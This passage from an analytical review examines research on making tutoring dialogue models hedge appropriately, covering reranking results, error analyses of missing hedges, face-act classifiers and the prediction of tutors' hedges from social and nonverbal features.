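If the published scores are averages, fine-tuned DialoGPT and BART did about as well as a program that hedged at random, as often as the training data did, and BlenderBot did somewhat better. If the scores are for hedges alone, all three models beat that program, but only BlenderBot beat a coin toss. The error counts discussed below fit the first interpretation better. Either way the results are poor, and Abulimiti and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had not taught the models to hedge appropriately.

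The scores with reranking instead measure whether a model's candidates include a reply in the required manner and whether the classifier finds it. With a perfect classifier, and at least one hedged and one plain reply in every pool, any model would have scored 1.0, even if it couldn't tell when a hedge was needed. BART's improvement from 0.44 to 0.85 means that its 50 candidates usually included such a reply and that the classifier could usually find it, not that BART became a better judge of the situation. The result also shows that the models could produce many hedged replies, even though these didn't come first.

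Abulimiti and colleagues also used a simpler classifier, which looks for set phrases, to identify the kinds of hedge in the models' replies. The models produced several kinds without being told to, and had evidently learned the vocabulary of hedging from the tutors.

### What reranking did to the rest of the reply

Choosing hedged replies could have made the content worse. Several automatic measures suggest that it mostly didn't.

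One of them, BLEU, measures how many words or short phrases a generated reply shares with the tutor's actual reply. For single words, reranking raised BlenderBot's score from 11.2 to 12.3, lowered DialoGPT's from 11.4 to 10.9, and raised BART's from 2.7 to 6.0. BART started so low partly because its replies were short, which also left little room for phrases such as "I think you could". Its replies averaged 5.2 words, compared with 15.2 for the tutors, 14.5 for DialoGPT and 11.8 for BlenderBot.

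BARTScore is closer to coherence. It uses a language model to estimate how probable a reply is given the conversation so far, and a score nearer to zero means a more probable reply:

| Replies | BARTScore after fine-tuning | BARTScore with reranking |
|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | −3.92 | −3.98 |
| DialoGPT | −5.62 | −4.79 |
| BART | −4.33 | −4.24 |

BlenderBot's score fell very slightly and the other two rose. On average, selecting for manner did little or no harm to coherence, at least as measured by BARTScore. That average includes the turns where the program found no match and used its first candidate, so it doesn't show whether a hedge would have been harder to fit in at those points.

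The real tutors' replies scored −6.44, worse than any of the models' replies. This suggests that the models' replies were more predictable than those of the people they were learning from, not that the tutors were incoherent. Teenagers laugh, interrupt themselves and bring up things that no one would expect from a transcript.

Another measure, perplexity, is a version of the training loss, and a lower value means that a model predicted the tutors' actual words better. BART had the lowest perplexity, at 34.9, while BlenderBot had 69.3 and DialoGPT 72.4. The comparison is rough because the models do not all split text into tokens the same way. Still, BART was not the best at hedging after fine-tuning, which fits the earlier point that a lower loss does not guarantee tact.

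### The errors that remained

Even with the right label, the systems sometimes replied in the wrong manner. Abulimiti and colleagues could have enlarged the pool to reduce these errors, but they kept it at 50 to study them. They examined 1,395 replies from the three models, close to the 1,410 that the models would produce for 470 test turns.

An error counted as over-generation if the system hedged when the tutor had not, and as under-generation if the system did not hedge when the tutor had. Under-generation made up 86.7% of the errors and over-generation 13.3%.

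The reranking procedure can go wrong in only two ways. The classifier may give a candidate the wrong label, so that the program outputs a plain reply in the belief that it is a hedge, or the reverse. Abulimiti and colleagues called this a classification error. Alternatively, none of the 50 candidates has the required label and the program falls back on the likeliest one. They called this a goal mismatch. The two causes were distributed very differently:

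| Cause | Share of under-generation errors | Share of over-generation errors |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | 15.3% | 92.5% |
| Goal mismatch | 84.7% | 7.5% |

So the classifier caused nearly all of the system's unnecessary hedges. When the system failed to hedge, it was usually because the model had produced no recognisable hedge in 50 attempts.

These percentages are shares of each type of error, not of all the replies. Abulimiti and colleagues counted 218 goal mismatches among the under-generation errors and 3 among the over-generation errors. Working back from the shares in the table gives roughly 257 under-generation errors and 40 over-generation errors, or about 300 errors in 1,395 replies, a little over a fifth. Goal mismatch accounts for about three quarters of the errors and occurs in about 16% of the replies.

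Abulimiti and colleagues also give a figure of 18% for cases where the pool lacked the right strategy, but they do not make clear what it is a percentage of. If they meant 18% of all replies, that would be about 250, which is not far from the 221 goal mismatches.

Abulimiti and colleagues give a puzzling example of a classification error. A pupil insists that the answer is two, and the tutor replies "We just found out". The tutor then laughs and moves on with "okay problem four is four". The system's reply was "We just found out the answer is two x equals three", which repeats the tutor's earlier words. The paper says the classifier mislabelled this reply as a hedge. But the program was selecting for a plain reply, so it should have discarded any reply labelled a hedge. More likely, the classifier labelled the reply as plain and the human annotator counted "just" as a hedge. The classifier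 may have been right, because "just" here means "a moment ago" and doesn't soften the sentence.

The example of goal mismatch is clearer. The tutor tells the pupil that there are only two things to do next and asks what they are. The pupil suggests moving $x$ to the other side. When the tutor asks whether they should do that now, the pupil answers "mmm I dont know" and trails off. The human tutor then supplies the other option, hedging with "would": "Well the other one would be to divide three by thirty six". The system instead replies "What do you think we should do, what's the next step".

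The system's question makes sense as a next line and closely resembles the one the tutor had just asked, but the pupil had failed to answer that one. Abulimiti and colleagues describe the pupil as flailing and think that a series of unanswerable questions would only add to the stress. The system's question also threatens the pupil's face by inviting another failure in front of the tutor. The missing hedge is only part of the problem, because the system asked for a step while the tutor offered one. A hedged question such as "What do you think we could maybe do next?" would have left the pupil just as stuck.

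Abulimiti and colleagues tentatively attribute such errors to the model's tendency to favour coherence, writing that the coherence goals "may be trumping the social goals". The candidates are all attempts at a coherent reply, and sometimes none of them has the right manner.

### Errors and rapport

To test this explanation, Abulimiti and colleagues turned to the observers' rapport ratings, divided them into three levels and counted the goal mismatches at each:

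| Type of goal mismatch | High rapport (5–7) | Medium rapport (3–5) | Low rapport (1–3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-generation | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Under-generation | 13 | 130 | 75 |

Three over-generation errors are too few to support any conclusion, as Abulimiti and colleagues acknowledge. The under-generation errors look more informative. The systems left out 75 hedges when rapport was low and only 13 when it was high. Madaio and colleagues' results suggest that speakers take more care over face when rapport is low, so the models may have been least tactful with the pupils who most needed tact, which would be worrying.

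But Abulimiti and colleagues offer a simpler reason. The tutors hedged more when rapport was low (264 hedges, compared with 42 when rapport was high), so the systems had more hedges to miss. Dividing the errors by these counts gives 0.28 for low rapport and 0.31 for high rapport. By that rough measure, the systems missed hedges about equally often in both.

Abulimiti and colleagues say that the counts come from the test data, but the test set contains only 235 hedged turns across all levels of rapport, and the counts of 264 and 42 alone total 306. They may have counted clauses instead of turns. They also give no count of hedges for medium rapport, where most of the errors occurred. The table is consistent with their explanation but adds little support, because a system that missed hedges at a constant rate regardless of rapport would produce much the same pattern.

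### The proposal to represent social state

By the end of the error analysis, Abulimiti and colleagues state their claim more strongly, writing that a "fundamental discrepancy between competing goals" leaves end-to-end models unable to learn when hedges are appropriate. In their conclusion, they describe an important conflict between a language model's primary goal of coherence and the social goal of managing face.

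The researchers acknowledge several limits of the experiment. The models worked only from transcripts, while the tutors could see and hear their partners. Treating all hedges as one category also hid differences in what they do. The tutors were untrained teenagers, and the researchers, who also teach, found a few places where they thought a hedge was important but the tutor had not used one. Each "correct" label is therefore a record of what one teenager did, and a system that disagreed with it was not always wrong.

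Abulimiti and colleagues' main conclusion is that they could get models to generate hedges, but not necessarily "where they were needed most". Because how a speaker phrases something depends partly on what the other person has just said, they argue that future systems will need "an underlying representation of the social state of the dialogue". They do not specify what it should contain. As a first step, they suggest studying how hedges follow from the level of rapport and from other conversational moves, and then using reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, to work out where hedges should go.

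The proposal by Abulimiti and colleagues would bring back the kind of record that Rea and SARA kept, but in a system that uses a language model to generate its replies.

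## What the goal-mismatch errors do and do not show

Whether a model needs a record of the social state depends partly on why it left out the hedges. If it favours coherent content over tact, something has to represent the pupil's side of the conversation. If the problem is how the program generates candidate replies, changing that method would be a simpler fix. The 2023 error analysis isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but its numbers support more conclusions than Abulimiti and colleagues drew from them.

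### A label for the remaining errors

Abulimiti and colleagues identified goal mismatches by elimination. They compared the human annotator's and the classifier's labels for each generated reply, and attributed some of the errors to the classifier. They counted every other error as a goal mismatch, so the two causes add up to exactly 100% for each type of error. They did not use any measurement of coherence to assign the goal-mismatch label.

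The researchers also never varied coherence. To show that one goal interferes with another, an experimenter would normally strengthen or weaken the first and measure the effect on the second. But all three models had the same training objective, and the program always ranked candidates by log-probability. The conflict between goals is therefore a hypothesis about why some pools of candidates contained no hedge.

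Even the elimination was imperfect, because the annotators saw only the reply that the program chose. For example, if the classifier missed a hedge in the ninth candidate, the program would fall back on its first candidate. If that candidate had no hedge, the annotator's label would match the classifier's, and the error would count as a goal mismatch even though the classifier had caused it.

Abulimiti and colleagues suspected the classifier because its published F1 was about 94%, while the best reranked system scored 85%. The gap between these scores is a poor guide to how many hedges the classifier missed, because the first measures how well the classifier labels human speech and the second measures how often a system's manner matched the tutor's.

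### How many pools had no hedge

Each of the three models attempted all 235 hedged turns in the test set, so the program searched for a hedge about 705 times. The result was a goal mismatch in 218 of these searches, or about 31%. That percentage is an estimate from the published counts, and Abulimiti and colleagues do not report it.

Is 31% a lot? Suppose the 50 candidates were independent attempts, each with the same probability $q$ of containing a hedge. The chance that a pool has none is

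$$P(\text{no hedge}) = (1-q)^{50}$$

In the training data, 13.6% of turns had a hedge. With $q = 0.136$, the formula gives 0.07%, so the whole experiment should have produced at most one such pool. To get 31%, $q$ would have to be about 2.3%. By this calculation, the models hedged at a sixth of the tutors' usual rate in places where a tutor had hedged. That would strongly suggest that something was actively suppressing hedges.

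Both assumptions are doubtful, though. The rate could vary between contexts. If a model gave hedges almost no chance in 31% of these contexts and about a 20% chance in the rest, its average would match the training data and 31% of the pools would still have no hedge. Such a model would have no general bias against hedging and would differ from the tutors only in where it hedges.

The assumption of independence is false because the candidates came from beam search, which often returns near copies of the same reply, such as "What's the next step", "So what's the next step" and "What's the next step then". If the 50 candidates were equivalent to only eight independent ones, 31% of the pools would lack a hedge even if hedges appeared at the training rate of 13.6%.

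A list of the most probable replies can also miss a common manner altogether. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 1% to each of 60 plain wordings and 0.1% to each of 400 hedged wordings. Hedged replies then have a total probability of 40%, so 50 random draws would contain about 20 of them, but the 50 most probable replies are all plain. Real hedges may well be spread out like this, because "I think", "maybe", "could" and "just" combine in many ways with the same instruction. Each extra word also lowers the probability of the whole sentence, which puts hedged wordings at a disadvantage unless the program corrects for length. Keeping fifty replies therefore doesn't solve the problem with greedy decoding in the earlier 30% example.

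So the 31% is only weak evidence of how much probability the models assigned to hedging. The obvious check is to sample 50 replies at random from the same models and count again.

### Is there a real conflict of goals?

At each of the 218 turns, the human tutor had given a hedged reply in the same conversation. If the tutors' replies made sense, coherence and tact were compatible at every turn, and any conflict must lie in the model. Where the program did find hedged candidates, choosing them did little harm to the automatic coherence scores.

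The differences between the three models also fit the conflict hypothesis poorly. After reranking, BlenderBot and BART had F1 scores of 0.84 and 0.85, but DialoGPT reached only 0.64. If the few unnecessary hedges were spread evenly over the models, DialoGPT missed between 50% and 60% of the tutors' hedges, and the other two missed about a quarter each. The range covers both ways the researchers might have calculated F1. DialoGPT would then account for slightly more than half of all the missed hedges.

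If coherence came at the expense of tact, the most coherent model should miss the most hedges. The difference between the models is in the opposite direction, since DialoGPT had the worst BARTScore of the three before and after reranking. However, three models are very few, and BARTScore is a rough measure that rated the real tutors below all of them.

Abulimiti and colleagues suggest that DialoGPT's architecture may not suit social dialogue. DialoGPT treats the history and the reply as one continuous text, whereas the other two models have a separate component for reading the history. But most current chatbots also use one continuous text, and they hedge readily. Another possible explanation is the rule that stopped a model from using the same pair of words twice. Because DialoGPT has a single text, the rule may have covered the history as well, depending on the software. If so, DialoGPT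 could not have used "I think" after a tutor or pupil had just said it. This is speculation, but someone with the code could check it quickly.

The rapport counts may be less inconsistent than they looked. The 264 hedges at low rapport and 42 at high rapport are too many for the test set, but both numbers are divisible by three. If Abulimiti and colleagues counted each turn once for each model, the total would be 705, which leaves 399 for medium rapport:

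| Rapport | Hedges, counted once per model | Goal mismatches | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 264 | 75 | 28% |
| Medium | 399 (inferred) | 130 | 33% |
| High | 42 | 13 | 31% |

If this reconstruction is right, it supports the researchers' explanation that the tutors simply hedged more at low rapport. It does not particularly support the conflict hypothesis. A conflict that sharpened as the social stakes rose should have produced a higher rate at low rapport. We would expect a flat rate if the decoder drops hedges for reasons unrelated to the relationship, or if the conflict has constant strength.

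### Rare wordings and missing signals

Hedges were in the minority in training, which may have reduced the models' use of them in more than one way. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) found that neural language models give too little probability to sequences from the language they were trained on, especially rare ones, and too much to ill-formed sequences. Hedging was not rare in the tutoring data, but almost every individual hedged sentence was. Small shortfalls in probability across hundreds of wordings could add up to a noticeable shortage of hedges.

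The lopsided errors fit this explanation. The researchers traced 218 missing hedges to pools without a hedged reply, but only three unnecessary hedges to pools without a plain one, so the less common manner was usually the one missing. But the same pattern would appear if hedges made replies less coherent, so the asymmetry alone can't show which explanation is right. Training on data in which most turns contain a hedge would distinguish the two. If the pools then began to lack plain replies, frequency would be the cause.

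The models also lacked information that the tutors had. A model given only the transcript has no information about whether a pupil has looked up for help or is still writing. In their follow-up work on predicting hedges, Abulimiti and colleagues recorded smiles, nods and whether each speaker was looking at the partner, at the worksheet or elsewhere. They then used Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs. The gaze of both tutor and pupil had a significant effect, which the researchers confirmed by removing features and testing the predictor again.

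Some hedges may be missing from the transcript. Raphalen and colleagues point out that hedges can have a nonverbal component, such as looking away while criticising somebody. A tutor who looks at the worksheet and says "that's wrong" in a gentle voice may have softened the criticism without using any of the words annotators look for.

However, missing information explains the poor results of the fine-tuned models better than it explains the pools without hedges. A model that lacks the information to predict when to hedge should give hedging roughly its average probability everywhere. According to the formula above, independent draws at that rate would almost always include a hedge. Reranking also used the tutor's label to determine when to look for a hedge, so missing information about the right moment was no longer the obstacle.

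Missing information is a stronger explanation when combined with beam search. Without the tutor's reason for hedging, the model can't raise the probability of a hedge where one is needed, and beam search then leaves hedges out because it favors the most likely wordings. Together these could produce many pools without hedges even if coherence and tact never conflicted. I think this is the simplest explanation of the 2023 results, though nobody has tested it.

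### The tutor's choice as the standard

All of these counts treat the tutor's manner as the correct one. Under the broad definition of a hedge, "It's actually eight" is hedged and "It's eight" is not, so if the tutor said the first and the model offered only versions of the second, that counts as a goal mismatch. Few pupils would mind the difference. Another tutor, or the same tutor on another day, might have spoken plainly at the same point. This affects how much the missing hedges matter, though it doesn't explain why the pools lacked them. Nobody has counted how many of the 218 replies would have embarrassed a pupil.

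The same difficulty arises in comparisons of dialogue acts, the jobs that utterances do in a conversation, such as asking a question, giving an opinion or showing that one is listening. Maitra, French and von der Wense (2025), in *Dialogue Acts as a Lens on Human–LLM Interaction*, gave two chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, the first 30 lines of telephone conversations between strangers and had them produce the next line. A classifier then labelled the acts in the human and generated lines:

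| Dialogue act | Human | Llama 2 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of fact or experience | 35.3% | 18.2% | 17.6% |
| Statement of opinion | 23.5% | 36.4% | 35.3% |
| Yes–no question | 18.5% | 27.2% | 29.4% |
| Acknowledgement ("Uh-huh") | 11.8% | 13.6% | 11.8% |

The models gave more opinions and asked more questions than the people did. They acknowledged the other speaker about as often, but rarely in the same places. Llama 2 matched 20% of the human acknowledgements and Mistral 12%.

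These figures may rest on very few replies. Maitra and colleagues describe using 1,000 transcripts, but their precision, recall and accuracy scores are consistent with exactly 21 scored replies for Llama 2 and 15 for Mistral. If so, the 20% is one acknowledgement out of five and the 12% is one out of eight. Maitra and colleagues also warn that several acts could be appropriate at the same point, so treating one human reply as the gold standard may exaggerate the models' departures from human norms.

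The method is still useful for thinking about goal mismatch. In the example of the flailing pupil, the tutor and the system performed different acts, a difference that doesn't show up in an analysis that records only whether a reply contains a hedge. In some of the 218 errors, too, the hedge may be missing because the system chose a poor act.

### How other studies separate social and coherence errors

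*Integrated taxonomy of errors in chat-oriented dialogue systems* (Higashinaka, Araki and colleagues, 2021) sorts errors into four levels, which give a different picture of that example. An utterance can fail as language, as a response to the previous turn, as part of the wider conversation, or as behaviour in society. Coherence, as most people use the word, belongs mainly to the second and third levels. Tact seems to belong to the fourth, which contains "lack of sociality" and "lack of common sense".

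"Lack of sociality" covers utterances that show no consideration for the other person or for a group. The example given is a system that responds to news of a trip abroad by calling the people of that country foolish. A missing hedge or a blunt but accurate correction would probably not qualify.

The question to the struggling pupil fits more easily at the third level, where Higashinaka and colleagues have a category for repetition that includes paraphrases and explicitly covers asking a question again. The system had asked for the next step just after the tutor had done so. By this standard, the main example of coherence being put ahead of tact is itself a failure of coherence. A model that kept better track of the conversation would have taken into account that the pupil had already failed to answer, and its reply would have been both more coherent and kinder.

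Lack of sociality made up at most 2.4% of the errors in each of the five Japanese systems that Higashinaka and colleagues examined. It made up none of the errors in a Japanese version of BlenderBot, where wrong information and self-contradiction together accounted for more than half. These figures don't show that the systems were tactful, because the researchers looked only at utterances that annotators had marked as actual or possible breakdowns, and a conversation can continue after someone has been embarrassed.

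Petrak, Moosavi and colleagues (2023), in *Learning From Free-Text Human Feedback*, applied a revised version of the taxonomy to 1,155 dialogues from six collections and also found few social errors. Only 5 of the 188 errors were classed as a lack of sociality, even though the revised category also included ignoring a greeting, which had previously counted as a faulty response. About half of the dialogues came from a search for user replies that resembled complaints, such as "how do you mean". In the randomly chosen half, users ignored the error and carried on in 42 of 58 cases. People who are saving face, their own or the system's, may be especially unlikely to complain, so a search for complaints could easily miss their dialogues.

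Social errors look far more common when the labels are broader. Petrak, Tran and Gurevych (2025), in *Towards Automated Error Discovery*, trained a program to recognise types of error, including types it had not seen in training. In one of their datasets, made up of conversations between people and chatbots, 65 of the 394 errors (16%) were labelled as a lack of empathy. In a much larger synthetic dataset, only 1.6% of the 18,543 errors were "antisocial", but 28% fell under "engagement", defined as lacking a behaviour or emotion that the situation calls for. Another 28% were coherence errors. A missing hedge could count as an engagement error, but the definition is too vague to tell.

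The boundary with coherence errors is also vague. Petrak and colleagues describe cases in the synthetic dataset in which a user mentions feeling unwell and the system recommends seeing a doctor. These replies are often labeled coherence errors because the user had not asked for advice. But unrequested advice is also an imposition in terms of face, so the objection might equally be social. There may also be no error at all, as the outputs of the two language models that Petrak and colleagues tested suggested for some of these utterances. When the same reply can be labeled either a coherence error or a social one, counting the labels won't show that one goal overrode the other.

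### Experiments that would isolate a conflict

The most direct test would use pairs of replies with the same content, such as "Subtract six from both sides" and "I think you could subtract six from both sides". Experimenters could write a pair for each of the 218 turns and ask people how well each version follows from the conversation, ignoring its tact. They could then compare these ratings with the models' probabilities for the two versions. If people find both versions equally coherent but a model assigns the plain one a much higher probability, something other than coherence explains the difference. If people also find the hedged version less coherent, then coherence and tact conflict at that turn.

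The experiment needs to separate a reply's coherence from how common its wording is. Log-probability depends on both, so the ratings have to come from people. For example, a hedged reply can have a low log-probability because it doesn't follow from the dialogue, or merely because tutors rarely use that wording.

A second experiment would vary the pressure towards coherence itself. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same tutoring data, each with a different weight $\lambda$ on an added reward for relevant content:

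$$L = L_{\text{next utterance}} - \lambda\, C$$

Here $C$ is the average relevance score of the model's own replies, from a scorer that rates hedged and plain versions of the same content equally. The researchers would sample each copy's replies at random and count how often it hedges where several tutors agree that a hedge is needed. If coherence competes with tact, hedges should become less frequent as $\lambda$ rises. If their number stays level, or rises because the model follows the pupil's difficulties more closely, the result would count against the conflict hypothesis.

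The other explanations need their own controls. Changing the share of hedges in the training data while keeping the number of turns fixed would measure the effect of their rarity. Adding notes on gaze and tone to the transcript would measure the effect of leaving those signals out. Having five or six tutors answer the same pupil would show how often a hedge is required. If the tutors split evenly on a turn, neither hedging nor failing to hedge should count as an error.

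## Predicting when to soften from the social state

A tutoring system that can produce hedges still has to decide when to use them, and Abulimiti and colleagues thought it would need a record of the social state to decide. Other researchers had already tried to label how each utterance affects the speakers' face, and those labels would be part of such a record.

### Face acts in requests for money

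Dutt, Joshi and Rosé (2020), in *Keeping Up Appearances*, labelled 296 online chats between strangers doing paid tasks. In each chat, one person had to persuade the other to give part of their pay to the charity Save the Children, and the other did not know the request was coming. Asking a stranger for money threatens face, so the chats contained many examples to label.

An utterance can raise or attack the positive or negative face of the speaker or the hearer, which makes eight "face acts". Asking for a donation attacks the hearer's negative face, and refusing to donate protects the speaker's own. The act closest to hedging is raising the hearer's negative face, for example by apologizing for the intrusion or asking for a smaller amount. About 5% of the persuaders' utterances did this.

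Two of the researchers labelled the data and, after revising their instructions five times, reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They then trained a classifier that combined BERT with a network for processing the earlier utterances. Its accuracy was 69%, and its F1, averaged equally over the labels, was 0.60. Without the earlier utterances, these fell to 66% and 0.57, so most of the useful information was in the utterance itself.

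The classifier's most common mistake was to find no face act where there was one. It also had trouble with utterances that do two things at once. A persuader who says that "even 50 cents goes a long way" makes the request smaller but also invites the hearer to feel generous. Refusals often came with thanks or praise for the charity, and the classifier sometimes detected the praise but missed the refusal.

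### A running estimate of success

Dutt and colleagues also had the network estimate, after every utterance, how likely the hearer was to donate:

$$o_j = \sigma(o_{j-1} + d_j)$$

Here $o_j$ is the estimate after utterance $j$, and $d_j$ is a number between −1 and 1 that the network assigns to that utterance given the earlier ones. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The network learned both tasks together, with three quarters of the weight on face acts and one quarter on donations. Its F1 for predicting donations rose from 0.545 to 0.672. Training on either task alone gave results close to chance, and a program that always predicted a donation would score about 0.44, since 231 of the 296 people donated. Learning to label face acts evidently helped the network predict donations.

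This is weaker evidence about facework than it looks. The labels partly contain the outcome, because agreeing to donate counts as raising the other person's positive face and refusing counts as protecting one's own negative face. The network made its prediction at the end of the chat, after many people had already agreed or refused. Dutt and colleagues also chose the cut-off between "will donate" and "won't" using the same chats they used for scoring, which tends to inflate the result.

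The effect of earlier utterances on the running estimate also fades quickly. Because the slope of $\sigma$ is never more than 1/4, each new utterance shrinks the effect of the previous estimate to a quarter or less. Dutt and colleagues print one chat with the estimate after each utterance, and setting $d_j$ to either +1 or −1 reproduces almost every number. The question "do you live in the states ?" raises the estimate from 0.34 to 0.79, and the answer lowers it to 0.45. Later, the hearer says they would prefer to give to other charities, and the estimate rises from 0.45 to 0.80. If $d_j$ was also about +1 or −1 in the other chats, the cut-off of 0.813 means that the network predicted a donation only when the last two utterances had both scored about +1. The network could still use earlier utterances when setting $d_j$, but the estimate itself is a poor record of how the conversation is going.

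Dutt and colleagues then measured how each face act changed the network's estimate. It rose slightly when persuaders reduced the imposition and fell when they praised the charity. These results describe the network's behavior, not donors' behavior, and some are implausible. Dutt and colleagues concede that the network wrongly treated the persuader's impositions as helpful.

### Adding the speaker's intention

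Soubki and Rambow (2024) argue in *Intention and Face in Dialog* that every face act has an intention behind it, so a classifier should do better if it is given the speaker's intention. They used dialogue acts as a stand-in for intentions. As a baseline, they trained Flan-T5, a small Google language model, on the same charity chats with two earlier utterances as context. This baseline alone beat the older classifier, with 73% accuracy and an average F1 of 0.63.

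They then added dialogue acts in two ways. One was to write an automatically chosen tag, such as "Yes-No-Question", after each utterance. The other was to train the model on both labelling tasks at once. They tried both methods with a coarse set of tags from research meetings and a finer set from telephone calls:

| System | Accuracy | F1: reducing the imposition | F1: criticising or disagreeing | F1: refusing |
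|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face acts only | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Meeting tags in the text | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Telephone tags in the text | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Trained on both tasks, meetings | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Trained on both tasks, telephone | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.54 |

The last three columns show the rarer face acts, leaving out one that is too rare for its scores to mean much. Soubki and Rambow conclude that dialogue acts help with rare face acts, but F1 improved for only one of these three, the act closest to hedging, and only with tags in the text.

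Their explanation is that the tags help rule out questions, which made up 20% of all utterances but only 7% of those that reduced an imposition. The counts support this only in part. With meeting tags, the system found 64 cases it had missed before and lost 20 it had found. It also dropped 50 false alarms but raised 101 new ones. Precision stayed at 0.47 while recall rose from 0.41 to 0.55. Much of the gain may come from using the label more often.

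Soubki and Rambow examined 180 answers scored as wrong from the system without dialogue acts, taking up to 25 for each label. In 33 of them the original label was wrong and the system was right, and in another 46 both labels applied, so the system's answer was at least defensible in 79 cases (44%). In 18 more, the system had given a label that belonged to an earlier utterance. The true share of defensible answers could be lower, because the researchers knew the system's answers when they judged the cases and their sample gives rare labels extra weight. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with Dutt and colleagues' finding that only 2% of utterances had more than one label. The systems are probably better than their scores suggest, and the labels less reliable.

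Better face-act labels would still not be enough to determine when a tutor should hedge, because a plain instruction and a hedged one perform the same face act and differ only in strategy. Soubki and colleagues note in their Wikipedia study that no dialogue corpus is labeled for these strategies. A face-act classifier could detect that a planned reply is an imposition, but not whether the particular listener needs it softened.

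### Predicting a tutor's next hedge

In their follow-up to the hedge-generation study, Abulimiti and colleagues studied when tutors hedge. They had 28 hours of usable recordings from 14 pairs of American teenagers. The tutors spoke 4,721 turns, of which 507 (10.7%) contained a hedge. For each tutor turn, a program predicted whether the tutor would hedge from a description of the previous four turns.

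The description of each turn was a list of 438 numbers, which covered:

| Feature | What it recorded |
|---|---|
| Turn embedding | The meaning of the words, converted into numbers by a language model |
| Rapport | Observers' ratings of short video clips |
| Conversational strategies | Self-disclosure, praise, friendly teasing and earlier hedges |
| Tutoring strategies | Deep and shallow questions, comments on the tutoring itself, explaining ideas, stating facts |
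| Dialogue acts | Six types, including yes–no questions and acknowledgements |
| Nonverbal behaviour | Smiles, nods and gaze |
| Task context | Session, problem, correctness of the answer, both pupils' test scores beforehand, and the number of sounds such as "um" and "oh" |

The test favoured the social record because people had labelled the rapport, strategies and nonverbal behaviour by hand, whereas a working tutor would have to estimate them. The rapport ratings may also have reflected the turn that the program had to predict, because observers watched whole clips that could include it. However, the record had no direct measure of the tutor's confidence, which Madaio and colleagues had linked to hedging, and the test scores were only a rough substitute.

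Abulimiti and colleagues trained two models based on decision trees, which did not use the embeddings, and three kinds of neural network. One network took in the features without any special treatment of their order. The second was an LSTM, which reads the turns in sequence, and the third was an LSTM with attention, which can give some turns more weight. To make up for the shortage of hedges, the researchers generated artificial examples of hedged turns, and they made the networks pay more for mistakes on the rarer class. The F1 scores were:

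| Model | Embeddings only | Social and task features only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple neural network | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| LSTM | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Decision trees (two models) | not tested | 0.24 | not tested |

A program that guessed at random, hedging as often as the tutors in the training data, scored 0.11. This baseline is easy to beat, since hedging at every turn would score about 0.19. The 95% intervals extend 0.05 to 0.07 either side of each model's score and all overlap, so it is unclear which model or set of features is best. But all three networks scored slightly lower with the social record and embeddings together than with embeddings alone, so there is no sign that the social record added anything to the words.

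The best LSTM had a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 0.52. Over 1,000 tutor turns, it would correctly predict about 56 of the tutors' 107 hedges, but also predict about 237 hedges where the tutors didn't hedge. If its predictions were used as the labels for reranking, the virtual tutor would hedge nearly three times as often as the teenage tutors did. The predictions were still informative, since tutors hedged in about 19% of the turns the model picked out and 7% of the others.

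### What the features contributed

Abulimiti and colleagues used Shapley values to find out which social and task features influenced the predictions. A Shapley value is the change in a prediction when a feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a model predicts a 10% chance of a hedge when it has no information, 16% when it has only the rapport rating, 14% when it has only the gaze, and 24% when it has both. Rapport adds 6 points when it comes first and 10 when it comes second, so its value is 8. Gaze adds 4 points when it comes first and 8 when it comes second, so its value is 6. The two values add up to 14, the full rise from 10% to 24%.

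The models were less likely to predict a hedge when rapport was higher, which agrees with the earlier finding that tutors hedge more when rapport is low. They were also less likely to predict one when the tutor gave praise or looked elsewhere, and when the pupil asked a deep question, had a higher test score or looked at the tutor. Abulimiti and colleagues suggest that tutors whose attention is elsewhere phrase things less carefully.

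Another gaze feature, "no gaze from tutor", also lowered the chance of a hedge. It is harder to interpret because annotators used it when no gaze appeared in the video, so it may partly reflect what the camera caught. A higher problem number also lowered the chance of a hedge. Abulimiti and colleagues take this to mean that tutors are more assertive about harder problems, though the pair may also just have settled in by the time they reach later problems.

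A correct answer was the only feature in their summary that raised the chance of a hedge. This fits poorly with the idea that tutors hedge to soften corrections, a conflict Abulimiti and colleagues do not discuss. One possible explanation is that tutors find it easier to be gentle with pupils who are doing well. But Shapley values explain a model's predictions, and these models were usually wrong when they predicted a hedge, so the values are weak evidence of the tutors' reasons.

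The researchers also retrained the models without one group of features at a time, a method called ablation:

| Model | All social and task features | No rapport | No conversational strategies | No tutoring strategies | No nonverbal behaviour | No task context | No dialogue acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| LightGBM (decision trees) | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.13 |
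| LSTM | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| LSTM with attention | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.22 |
| Simple neural network | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

In Abulimiti and colleagues' table, the LSTM with attention scored lowest without rapport features (0.20) and highest without tutoring strategies. They write instead that it did best without rapport, and suggest that attention made up for the loss. Taken at face value, the scores make rapport the most useful group of features for this model, but with intervals of about 0.05 either way, the differences between them could all be noise.

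The ablation can't single out gaze, because they removed gaze, smiles and nods together, yet they also present it as confirming that gaze matters. The tree models' scores collapsed without nonverbal behaviour, but they also collapsed without any of the other groups, often to about the level of the dummy program. Six different groups are unlikely to each be indispensable, and the neural networks show nothing similar, so something about how the tree models were retrained may be responsible. In two of the three networks, the largest drop came from removing dialogue acts, the same kind of information that Soubki and Rambow had added to face acts.

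### A tutor's choice and a better reply

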